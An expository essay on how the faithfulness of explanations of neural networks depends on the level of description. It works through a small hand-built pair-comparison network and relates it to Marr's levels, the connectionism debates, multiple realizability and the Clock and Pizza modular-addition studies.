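# How the faithfulness of an explanation depends on the level at which a neural network is described

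## One network, four descriptions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the products and passes on a result. Usually a training procedure, not a person, chooses the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The people who trained a network can therefore print every weight in it and still not know how it arrives at its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, liken them to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body but still has most of the body's workings left to explain.

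*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines the field as the study of a model's internal computations "at different levels of granularity", in relation to the model's behaviour. An explanation can list weights, name properties of the input that the network represents, trace a route through its connections, or give a short procedure that the network is thought to carry out. Each of these uses a different level of description, meaning a choice of which parts and states of the network to mention. Researchers want explanations at all of these levels to be faithful, which roughly means that they match how the network produces its output. But "match" may not mean the same thing at each level, and more than one explanation may match. These difficulties arise even in a network small enough to work through by hand.

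### The weights

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) construct such a network in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a philosophical paper on what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. The network takes four numbers, x1 to x4, which form two pairs. For now, each number is 0 or 1. The network outputs yes if the numbers match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. The task comes from psychology, where it is of interest because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons so far have not.

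The network has thirteen units: four for the input, one for the output, and four in each of the two hidden layers between them. Its weights form three matrices.

```
W1 =   1  -1   0   0     W2 =   1  -1   1   0     W3 =   1
      -1   1   0   0            1  -1   1   0            1
       0   0   1  -1           -1   1   0   1           -0.99
       0   0  -1   1           -1   1   0   1           -0.99
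```

The number in row i and column j of a matrix is the weight on the connection from unit i of one layer to unit j of the next. The network computes its first hidden layer by multiplying the input, written as a row, by W1 and replacing every negative result with zero. (This replacement is the function ReLU, where ReLU(n) is the larger of n and 0.) The network then does the same with W2 to get the second hidden layer, and with W3 to get the output. An output of 0 means yes and anything above 0 means no. The values the units take are the network's activations, which change with the input while the weights stay fixed.

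For the input (1,0,0,1), the right answer is yes because both pairs are unequal. Multiplying by W1 gives (1,−1,−1,1), and ReLU turns this into (1,0,0,1), which happens to match the input. Multiplying that by W2 gives (0,0,1,1), which ReLU leaves unchanged because it has no negative entries. The last step gives −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, meaning yes.

In the input (1,1,0,1), the first pair is equal and the second is not. W1 gives (0,0,−1,1), so the first hidden layer is (0,0,0,1). W2 gives (−1,1,0,1), so the second hidden layer is (0,1,0,1). The last step computes 1 − 0.99, so the output is 0.01, which means "no".

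This description of the network is complete, because thirty-six weights and one rule about negative numbers determine every activation and output for any input. But it doesn't include the concepts of pairs or sameness, and someone could use it to work out the correct output for all sixteen inputs without noticing that the network compares anything.

### Features

The first column of W1 makes the first hidden unit compute x1 − x2, or zero if that is negative. The second column makes the second unit compute x2 − x1, or zero if that is negative. At most one of the two units is above zero, and their sum is a = |x1 − x2|, the distance between the first two inputs. The third and fourth units do the same for the second pair, and their sum is b = |x3 − x4|. When the inputs are zeros and ones, a is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is not, and b does the same for the second pair.

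Both a and b are features, which are properties of the input that a network represents in its activations. A feature is often represented as a direction in activation space, where each point is one possible setting of a layer's units. Here a lies along the direction (1,1,0,0) in the first hidden layer, so it equals the sum of the first two units' activations. Neither unit represents a alone, because one activates only when x1 is larger and the other only when x2 is larger. In large models, researchers also study more than single units because one unit often responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of a concept and that the feature causally affect the behaviour associated with that concept.

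Rewriting the network in terms of a and b makes it much shorter. The four units of the second hidden layer hold ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The first two add up to |a − b|, so the output is

ReLU( |a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b ).

If a and b are both 0, this is 0. If both are 1, it is ReLU(−1.98), which is also 0. If one is 1 and the other 0, it is 0.01. That covers all sixteen inputs. The formula uses 0.99 rather than 1 because with 1, the expression inside the brackets would equal minus twice the smaller of a and b, which is never positive, and the network would answer yes to everything. The example simplifies one in Geiger, Ibeling, Zur and colleagues (2025), *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, where the objects to compare are shapes, each coded as two numbers, and the same formula appears with 1 − ε in place of 0.99.

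The network represents a twice, once as a sum over two units in the first hidden layer and once on the third unit of the second hidden layer. Barez and colleagues caution that a feature someone has found may be only one of several representations of the same concept. Their example is a language model's handling of refusal, which may involve many layers and components. Someone who found a in the first hidden layer and stopped looking would have found a real representation of it but missed the other.

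### Circuits

Features describe what a network's activations represent. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to an explanation, produces a given behaviour. In a diagram with a dot for each unit and an arrow for each nonzero weight, this network has twenty-four arrows, because twelve of its thirty-six weights are zero.

Feature a starts from x1 and x2, passes through the first two units of the first hidden layer, and then goes to units 1, 2 and 3 of the second. Feature b starts from x3 and x4, passes through the other two units of the first hidden layer, and then goes to units 1, 2 and 4 of the second. The two routes meet in units 1 and 2 of the second layer, which measure how far apart a and b are. Units 3 and 4 carry a and b separately to the output, where negative weights subtract them. When the inputs are all zeros and ones, this subtraction doesn't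 change any answer and only lowers the output for a "no" from 1 to 0.01. It can change the answer when the inputs are other numbers. On (0,1,0,2), for example, both pairs are unequal but by different amounts, so |a − b| is 1, and the answer is "yes" only because of the subtraction.

How much of this belongs in the circuit depends on the behaviour being explained. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a whole capability, which have to reproduce the network's performance on a set of inputs, from circuits for its decision on a single input. The network can get all sixteen answers right without units 3 and 4 of the second hidden layer. Its output is then |a − b|, which is 0 when the answer is yes and 1 when it is no, and eighteen of the twenty-four arrows are enough for that. On the input (1,1,0,1), only three of the eight hidden units are above zero (the fourth in the first hidden layer,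 and the second and fourth in the second), so an account of that single decision could be much shorter.

A list of units and connections does not specify the procedure they carry out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats finding a circuit and interpreting it as separate phases. In a network this small, it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing.

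### An algorithm, and a way to test it

A high-level algorithm is a short procedure with named variables that someone proposes as what the network computes. The one that Geiger and colleagues propose has two intermediate variables, B1 and B2, and a result, C:

- B1 is 1 if x1 = x2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if x3 = x4, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1, meaning yes, if B1 = B2, and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm compares the inputs in each pair, then compares the results. In the network, B1 corresponds to the first two units of the first hidden layer and is read as 1 when their activations are equal. With zeros and ones as inputs, these activations can be (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1). Only (0,0) counts as equal, so B1 gets the correct value. B2 works the same way on the other two units, and C is 1 when the output is 0. The four units of the second hidden layer correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

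The answers agree on sixteen inputs, but this is fairly weak evidence that the network gets them this way. A better test is an intervention, in which we set an internal state of a network or an algorithm to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and observe the effect. Suppose we run the network on (1,0,0,1) again, but after the first step we overwrite the first two hidden activations, (1,0), with (0,0), the values they would have had if the first pair had been equal. The first hidden layer is now (0,0,0,1). The rest of the computation goes as it did for (1,1,0,1), and the output is 0.01, so the answer changes from yes to no even though the input is the same.

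The matching intervention on the algorithm is to set B1 to 1. On this input B2 is 0, so the two now differ and C becomes 0, which is also a no. Geiger and colleagues state a general version of this agreement, covering every intervention that their translation between units and variables can express, and the network passes. (On numbers other than 0 and 1 the algorithm sometimes gets the network's answer wrong.)

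Trained networks are rarely organized this neatly. Training tends to spread information across overlapping sets of units, and when researchers trained a network on a version of this task, they had to rotate the coordinates of a hidden layer before they could match B1 and B2 to groups of units. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that looking at the trained weights gives no insight into whether the algorithm is there. We don't have to search for the algorithm in the hand-built network, so it is a poor guide to how hard interpretability is, though it better illustrates what would count as success.

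### What "faithful" is supposed to mean

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches how the network produces its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They worry that a judge might read a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and believe it shows how the model reached its prediction.

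Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. The small network shows why this distinction is useful. A rival explanation is that the network counts the ones in its input and answers yes if the count is even. This fits the two runs above, where (1,0,0,1) has two ones and gets a yes, and (1,1,0,1) has three and gets a no. The counting rule is right on all sixteen inputs, so its behavioural faithfulness on that set is perfect.

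Counting is still a bad account of what happens inside the network. The inputs (0,0,0,0), (1,1,0,0) and (1,1,1,1) contain zero, two and four ones, but all three produce the same first hidden layer, (0,0,0,0), so the later layers cannot recover the count. The pair-comparison algorithm is a better account because its intermediate variables correspond to something in the network, and changing that changes the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many ways of evaluating explanations depend on a usually unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, counting and pair comparison would have to be the same process.

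Explanatory faithfulness seems to be the right standard, and the counting rule fails it. The four remaining explanations all seem to match what the network does, but they differ in what they include. The matrices match trivially, because they are the network. The features a and b can be measured, and overwriting them changes the answer. Every arrow in the circuit is a nonzero weight, and the algorithm passed its intervention. Yet the algorithm has two intermediate variables where the network has eight hidden units. It treats the activations (1,0) and (0,1) as the same, although the matrices distinguish them. On the input (1,1,0,1), setting the second unit of the second hidden layer to 0 changes the answer from no to yes, and the algorithm has no variable that corresponds to that change.

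Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition does not obviously settle this. It requires the explanation's intermediate activations to match the network's closely at each layer. Taken literally, that counts against the pair-comparison algorithm, which skips a layer. But they also describe explanatory faithfulness as a property at the level of algorithms, which seems to favour the pair-comparison algorithm. They argue that a network has a unique idealised explanation for other explanations to match, but also endorse the remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". Perhaps these claims are compatible, but it takes some work to see how.

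Every number in the pair-comparison network is visible, so the problem isn't a lack of access either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes the reliance on indirect tests of faithfulness to the fact that nobody can directly observe a model's decision-making, which is reasonable for a language model. For the pair-comparison network, we still face a question that Jacovi and Goldberg raised and left open, which is what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare one such process with another. If "faithful" means "matches what the network really does", we have to specify what the network really does, and there are four candidates even in a network of thirteen units.

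## Marr's three levels and where neural networks fit

Researchers who sort explanations of neural networks by level usually borrow a scheme from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) argued that understanding any machine that processes information requires answering three different kinds of question about it. He used a supermarket cash register as his example.

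### Three questions about a cash register

At the computational level, we ask what the device does and why. The cash register adds, and Marr explains why by starting from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, paying for them in two piles should cost the same as paying in one, and returning an item should cancel its price. According to Marr, these conditions define addition, so addition is the right operation.

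At the algorithmic level, we ask how the device represents numbers and what steps it takes. A cash register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. At the implementation level, we ask which physical parts carry this out. A child with a pencil may carry out the same algorithm that runs on the register's transistors. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that runs a standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

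Claims at these levels can be false independently of each other. If the register's total depended on the order of the goods, it would not be adding. The explanation of why it adds can also fail by itself. In a shop that sells three items for the price of two, splitting the goods into two piles can change the bill, so addition alone is the wrong operation even if the register performs it perfectly. (Marr's conditions are also a little weaker than he suggests. Read as abstract algebra, they allow a rule that combines prices x and y into the cube root of x³ + y³, under which two one-dollar items cost $1.26. To exclude this, we have to assume that separate payments add up in the ordinary way.)

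A claim about the algorithm can be false even if every total is right, for example if the register works in binary rather than decimal. Correct answers can't test such a claim, but failures can help, because Marr notes that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or denied information they need. For example, Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm in 1976 for matching the images from the two eyes, but experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain doesn't use it. They replaced the algorithm in 1979 and kept the same theory of what the brain was computing. A claim about implementation is false if the parts it names don't carry out the algorithm, for example if it says the digits are stored on notched wheels when they are stored in electronic circuits.

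In Marr's terms, "it counts ones" and "it compares pairs" are the same claim about what the pair-comparison network computes on its sixteen inputs, but conflicting claims about its algorithm. Behavioural faithfulness only tests claims about what the network computes.

None of the four descriptions of that network covers the "why" question either. For a trained network, an answer would mention the task and the training. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from McCoy and colleagues. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, which suggests that they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this shouldn't matter. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write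 "30" more often. This explains a good deal without mentioning any part of the network.

### Four things called "level"

Marr's levels are different questions about the same device. But people also use "level" to mean the size of the parts, the amount of detail, or how abstract a concept is, and it is easy to confuse these meanings.

We can describe a computer as logic gates, machine instructions, a program in a language such as Lisp, or a device that does the accounts, and the components at each level are made of components from the level below. In *Marr's Three Levels*, the philosopher Ron McClamrock (1991) calls these levels of organization and argues that Marr's scheme conflates moving between them with changing the kind of description. Finding exactly three levels of organization in the brain would be a surprising empirical discovery, and McClamrock thinks the brain does not have exactly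 three. He proposes leaving the number open and asking Marr's three kinds of question at each level.

The same object can belong to different Marr levels, depending on which system we are analysing. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, discuss an Atari game player that learns and contains a convolutional network, a type of network suited to images. If we analyse the whole player, the convolutional network is part of the implementation. If we analyse only the player's visual system, the same network is the algorithm, and the hardware that runs it is the implementation.

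The amount of detail in a description is separate from its level. McClamrock compares an adder that makes errors only on astronomically large sums with one that makes them on any sum above 7. We can ignore the errors and call the first an adder, but not the second. In the pair-comparison network, the formula with 0.99 in it and the statement that the network compares a with b describe the same parts, but the formula specifies the output more exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the right amount of detail depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants a guarantee that a critical system is safe may need more detail than someone who wants to monitor or steer a model.

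The last sense concerns what a feature means. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who also apply Marr's levels to neural networks, give examples of features ranging from edges and ears in vision models to the Golden Gate Bridge and gender bias. A network could represent either an edge or gender bias as a direction in activation space, so an explanation that mentions gender bias is not necessarily at a higher level of description, even though it is natural to call gender bias the higher-level feature.

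These senses can vary independently. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, describe levels of abstraction, physical scale and Marr-style levels of explanation as "orthogonal". In McClamrock's example, only one of them changes. A programmer replaces a chip's raw numeric instructions with short names for what they do. The number and size of the pieces stay the same, but the programmer now describes them by their function.

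A level of description is closest to what McClamrock calls a level of organization. If we describe a network in terms of its units, for example, we can still ask either how they connect or what they are for.

### Where weights, features and circuits belong

Researchers disagree about which of Marr's levels the usual descriptions of a trained network belong to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the weights, the matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them at the implementation level. They say we know essentially everything about this level, so the interesting explanations are at higher levels. They place explanatory faithfulness at the algorithmic level. But their requirement that an explanation match the network layer by layer depends on how the network is built, which suggests that their algorithmic level isn't entirely separate from implementation.

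Vilas and colleagues put much more at the implementation level, including neurons, circuits and whole modules, which they treat as different levels of abstraction within it. An explanation at one of these levels can be complete while ignoring details that matter at another. They also add a level between algorithm and implementation for the basic operations from which a system builds its algorithms. This revives an idea from Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), which had four levels, including one for how an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms.

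Their running example is how a language model completes "The capital of France is". At the computational level, the model receives a subject (France) and a relation (capital) and has to supply the attribute that completes the fact. A candidate algorithm raises the scores of words associated with the subject, with the relation and with the two together, then combines the scores and outputs the highest-scoring word. The basic operation might be a kind of memory in which one vector detects a pattern and a paired vector supplies associated information. Only the implementation-level description identifies which of the model's layers do this. On this view, a researcher who has found only those layers has part of an explanation and should not yet claim to know the algorithm.

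Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, argue that Marr's levels apply only trivially to a trained network until someone works out what its states represent. Until then, we can say only that its representations are its vectors of activations and its algorithm is the forward pass, the layer-by-layer calculation that turns an input into an output. This description is true of every such network, so it gives no information about any particular one. They add that Hamrick and Mohamed's analysis avoids the problem by applying the levels to the learning system, where the algorithm is the procedure that trains the network, and so doesn't explain what the trained network represents.

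Davies and Khakzar therefore classify the usual methods differently. They treat the search for features as the study of representations and the search for circuits as the study of algorithms, which places both at Marr's middle level. Ku and colleagues place both at the implementation level. Their list for that level includes circuits, activation patching (replacing an activation with one from another run) and sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break activations down into features. For the algorithmic level they turn mostly to psychologists' methods, such as studying a model's errors or asking it how similar two colours are. But they say that neural networks "blur the line" between the two levels, so they may not hold firmly to this classification.

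Some of this disagreement seems to be about words. "The first two hidden units connect to units 1, 2 and 3 of the next layer" is a claim about implementation, and someone could refute it by finding a zero among the weights. "The first two hidden units together hold the distance between the first two inputs" is a claim about representation, and to refute it we would have to find inputs for which the sum of the units' activations differs from the distance. Both claims could appear in a report on the same circuit, so it doesn't make much sense to assign a circuit or feature to a level without looking at what someone is claiming about it.

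The weights are less of an exception than they seem, because the level at which multiplying by W1 belongs depends on the question. It is implementation if we are asking how the network compares pairs, but an algorithm if we are asking what a graphics chip is doing, since another chip could run it too. Davies and Khakzar's trivial answer is therefore an algorithm in Marr's sense, though not the one people wanted to find.

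I would still count one disagreement, about evidence, as substantive. Vilas and colleagues think that finding the parts responsible for a behaviour leaves most of the algorithmic work undone, but classifying circuit discovery as algorithmic makes it easy to assume that the work is finished.

### The dispute over "mere implementation"

Psychologists had a similar argument in 1985 about connectionist models, the ancestors of today's neural networks. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had proposed a model of human memory in which each memory is spread over many connections instead of having its own location. Donald Broadbent replied in *A question of levels* (1985). According to *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1985), he granted that the brain probably stores memories this way, but held that this is a fact about implementation. He argued that psychological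 theories belong at the computational level, so psychological evidence has no bearing on how memories are stored.

Rumelhart and McClelland answered that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level, where they placed both their own model and its main competitors. Broadbent had pointed out that a system with localized storage can compute anything a distributed system can. They replied that this equivalence is too weak. For example, two sorting procedures can produce the same sorted list, even though one takes far longer than the other as the list grows. Psychologists measure how long people take and how their performance degrades under bad conditions, and those measurements are evidence about the procedure people use.

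A better objection is that the network is like assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from a program in a language such as Pascal. If the two are equivalent, we could just study the Pascal program. Rumelhart and McClelland reply that the two match exactly only because a compiler made one from the other. If someone had written the assembly code directly, there might be no corresponding Pascal program. This reply is fairly strong for trained networks, since training adjusts the weights without starting from a high-level algorithm. The pair-comparison network is unusual because people designed it to carry out the algorithm that they then found in it.

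Rumelhart and McClelland preferred an analogy from physics, which they credited to Paul Smolensky. Newtonian mechanics is simpler to use than quantum theory and gives the same predictions over much of its range, but it is an approximation, and physicists can use quantum theory to work out where it fails. In psychology, one rival model had a separate detector, called a logogen, for each word, and its supporters had to decide how many logogens a word has. In a distributed model, something can behave like half a logogen, so the answer need not be a whole number.

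Traditional models of thought use symbols that stand for concepts, and rules for manipulating those symbols. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed that the units of a connectionist network work at a finer grain, between concepts and neurons, with many units doing the job of one symbol. The network satisfies a large number of soft numerical constraints at once. Described in terms of concepts, it can seem to follow hard rules, but its behaviour will typically deviate from them because the network does not compute by applying those rules.

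The pair-comparison network has a simple deviation of this kind. On zeros and ones, the algorithm "answer yes if both pairs are unequal" matches the network exactly. On the input (1, 0, 0.001, 0), both pairs are unequal, so the algorithm answers yes. But the distances are 1 and 0.001, so the network's output is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008, which means no. As in the physics analogy, we can use the lower-level description to work out exactly where the higher-level one fails. Here, the formula shows that they disagree whenever neither distance is zero and one is more than 199 times the other.

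Whether trained networks generally deviate from their high-level descriptions in this way is an empirical question that Smolensky's argument can't settle. He presented his position as a set of hypotheses about human cognition, and he said he was unsure whether connectionist models had enough power for high-level tasks. Language models have made that doubt look dated, but they haven't shown that every symbolic description of a network is only approximate. A network could in principle follow some rule exactly over all the inputs anyone cares about. The 1985 exchange does establish the more limited point that a description of a network's internal workings can compete with other algorithms and needn't just describe how one of them is implemented.

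### Removing parts one at a time

If most of the evidence about networks concerns their parts, one way to find out how much it reveals about the algorithm is to study a machine whose workings we already know. McClamrock mentions a thought experiment by Keith Oatley in which explorers find an ordinary microcomputer on a distant planet and study it with various research methods, without knowing what it is.

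In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, transistor by transistor, and treated three video games as its behaviours. In one experiment they disabled transistors one at a time and checked which games still ran. This imitated lesion studies, in which neuroscientists examine what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Disabling some transistors had no effect, while disabling others stopped every game or only one.

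The chip has no parts for particular games. Its transistors make up general-purpose components, such as circuits for adding, and a game is a program that uses them. Calling a transistor in the last group a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore be misleading, even though Donkey Kong doesn't run without it and the other games do. The lesion results correctly described the implementation but suggested a false account of how the chip works.

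One can do the same experiment by hand on the pair-comparison network, by holding each of the eight hidden units at 0 in turn and running all sixteen inputs made of zeros and ones.

| Hidden unit held at 0 | Wrong answers | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit 1 | 4 of 16 | First pair is (1,0) |
| Layer 1, unit 2 | 4 of 16 | First pair is (0,1) |
| Layer 1, unit 3 | 4 of 16 | Second pair is (1,0) |
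| Layer 1, unit 4 | 4 of 16 | Second pair is (0,1) |
| Layer 2, unit 1 | 4 of 16 | Only the first pair is unequal |
| Layer 2, unit 2 | 4 of 16 | Only the second pair is unequal |
| Layer 2, unit 3 | 0 of 16 | |
| Layer 2, unit 4 | 0 of 16 | |

Every row is true. A reader who already suspects that the network compares pairs can see the algorithm in the last column, partly because the column is already worded in terms of pairs. The raw result for the first unit of layer 2 is only that the network now fails on (1,0,0,0), (1,0,1,1), (0,1,0,0) and (0,1,1,1). McClamrock uses the heart to make the general point. Someone who thought the heart's function was to make noise would make careful, accurate measurements of the resonant frequency of its chambers.

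Experiments on parts can still help find algorithms. Removing one part at a time is crude, but swapping in a value from another input, as in the earlier test of B1, checks a specific prediction of a specific algorithm. The microprocessor is also an awkward comparison for a network trained on a single task, because much of what distinguishes one game from another on a general-purpose chip is in the program, not the wiring.

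Vilas and colleagues suggest a more useful standard from the philosophy of statistics. A test of a proposed mechanism is severe if it would very probably have exposed a false proposal. They recommend checking whether methods meet this standard by trying them on systems whose design is known. The lesion table does poorly by this standard as a test of whether a unit matters. In the table, the fourth unit of layer 2 has no role, although the answer on (0,1,0,2) depends on it.

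## The same algorithm in different networks

Marr's cash register and his child with a pencil can add by the same method, although they have no parts in common. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that different lower-level arrangements can carry out, or "realize", the same higher-level state or algorithm. If many networks realize the same algorithm, an explanation that names it may be true of all of them and still leave out how each one works.

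### Octopuses, money and jade

Hilary Putnam made multiple realizability famous in *Psychological Predicates* (1967). Some philosophers at the time held that every type of mental state is a type of brain state. Putnam replied that an octopus can presumably be hungry, although the physical state behind its hunger is probably different from the one behind a mammal's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he argued that distinct physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds, so those mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

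Jerry Fodor extended the argument to other sciences in *Special Sciences* (1974). Economists have generalizations about monetary exchange, but people can pay with shells, banknotes or a signed cheque. A physical description that covered every payment would be a long list joined by "or", and physicists have no laws about the things on such a list as a group. Fodor thought this was no defect in economics, and that reductionists were wrong to demand that every economic or psychological kind match a physical kind.

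In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Jaegwon Kim used the same premise to argue against Fodor. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample tested were jadeite, the results would give us no reason to expect the same of nephrite, so there are no laws about jade as such. If the realizers of pain differ as much as Fodor supposed, then findings about pain in humans are no guide to pain in octopuses, and psychology splits into a separate science for each kind of creature. One possible reply is that the realizers of pain, unlike the two minerals, share an organization, and that some findings follow from that organization alone. In neural networks, we can check whether any findings do follow from it alone.

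Polger and Shapiro (2016), in *The Multiple Realization Book*, question how often multiple realization happens. They require more than a physical difference between two things. The differences that make them separate kinds under one classification must be among the features that make them the same kind under another. Corkscrews that pull corks by different mechanisms meet this requirement, but corkscrews that differ only in colour don't, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. The book's most impressive case of a brain reorganizing itself, according to a BSPS review, is a set of experiments in which researchers rewired ferrets' auditory cortex to process vision. Polger and Shapiro don't count this as multiple realization, because the rewired cortex doesn't work in a relevantly different way from visual cortex.

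### Why the parts still matter

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that wanting to know the algorithm doesn't justify ignoring the parts. They accept that mental kinds are not identical to brain kinds if several physical kinds can realize them, but they deny that psychologists can therefore study the mind without studying brains or artificial networks.

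Their example is chess, which people can play with plastic pieces, on a computer, or with coconuts in the sand. A pawn's material is irrelevant to a player who knows the rules. But an observer trying to work out the rules could learn a lot from noticing that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, which suggests that they move in the same way. This clue is useful where it exists, even though a game with coconuts might not provide it.

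This bears on the old complaint, renewed by Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, that neural networks are "mere implementation". McGrath and Russin reply that psychologists rarely specify a higher-level theory fully enough for its implementation to be uninteresting. If a language model implements grammatical structure, for example, researchers can still find out which grammatical operations it uses, and may revise the theory as a result. On the opposite side of the debate, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that neuroscience has plainly helped psychology, and concluded that mental states are not multiply realized. McGrath and Russin think this argument makes the same mistake, because it assumes that multiple realization would make neuroscience irrelevant to psychology.

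Researchers who study a trained network are like the observer who doesn't know the rules. But the argument establishes only that the parts can be informative, and the "Donkey Kong transistors" show that they can also mislead.

### Three ways for networks to be alike

Networks can share an algorithm but have different weights. In the pair-comparison network, we can reorder the four units of each hidden layer, moving their weights with them, without changing any answer. Reordering alone gives 576 networks with different matrices. By Polger and Shapiro's test, these networks are not different realizations, because the order of the units doesn't contribute to comparing pairs.

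Another variant replaces the first two hidden units with ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), and changes the second pair in the same way. This requires adding a constant before the ReLU, which most real networks allow. One of the two units is active when both inputs are 1 and the other when both are 0, so they detect agreement, whereas the original units detect difference. With the later weights unchanged, the new network gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs, and B1 and B2 still correspond to its hidden units. Both networks compare the inputs in each pair, but in different ways, so they can give different answers on numbers other than 0 and 1. On (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), the original answers yes and the variant answers no.

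Networks can also compute the same function by different algorithms, such as comparing pairs and counting ones, and this possibility is quite general. Recurrent networks feed their own activations back in at the next time step. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that, for any chosen number of steps, every recurrent network has a counterpart without feedback that produces the same outputs from the same inputs.

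The remaining possibility is that two networks run the same algorithm under one description and different algorithms under another. The best-studied example is a network that learns to add.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 59. Given any a and b from 0 to 58, the network has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by 59.

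Such a network first turns each number into a vector, called its embedding. After training, the embeddings usually lie on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59, so its coordinates are (cos wa, sin wa). The Clock and Pizza procedures both start from these circles but combine a and b differently.

In the Clock procedure, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, the network adds the two angles by using the standard identities

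cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. To compute this score, the network has to multiply a number that comes from a by one that comes from b. Transformers can do this through attention, which sets how much each part of the input contributes.

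In the Pizza procedure, the network averages the two embeddings. The result is the midpoint between two points on the circle, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) ).

This midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the required angle, possibly on the far side of the centre. Doubling its angle gives the right direction in either case. The score for c is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

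On a twelve-hour clock, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. In the Clock procedure, we add these angles to get 390°, or 30°, which is 1 o'clock. In the Pizza procedure, we find the midpoint of the two positions, which is at 15° and about a quarter of the way out from the centre, and double its angle to get 30°. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. Since 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, no procedure that uses only the midpoint can give both answers. On a circle of 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite get weak scores. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another.

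To find out which procedure a network uses, Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention is constant, so it can add embeddings but can't use attention to multiply them. If a network averages the embeddings first, a small change to a's embedding should affect the scores in the same way as the same change to b's. The similarity between these effects (1 means identical) was 0.99 in the constant-attention network and 0.33 in the ordinary one. They also measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its overall variation. This ratio should be low for Pizza, whose scores depend on a − b, and high for Clock. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

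When the constant-attention network was reduced to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The comparison favours Pizza, but high percentages are easy to get here. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that when artificial scores are generated from either procedure, the functions associated with the other still explain 81% of the variance.

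The Pizza explanation also has a gap at the step that doubles the angle. Zhong and colleagues checked this step by listing what the responsible layers output for every possible input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that this treats those layers as a black box, and argue that the layers double the angle by carrying out a kind of numerical integration. So an explanation with explanatory faithfulness at one level can contain a step with only behavioural faithfulness at the level below.

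### One algorithm after all?

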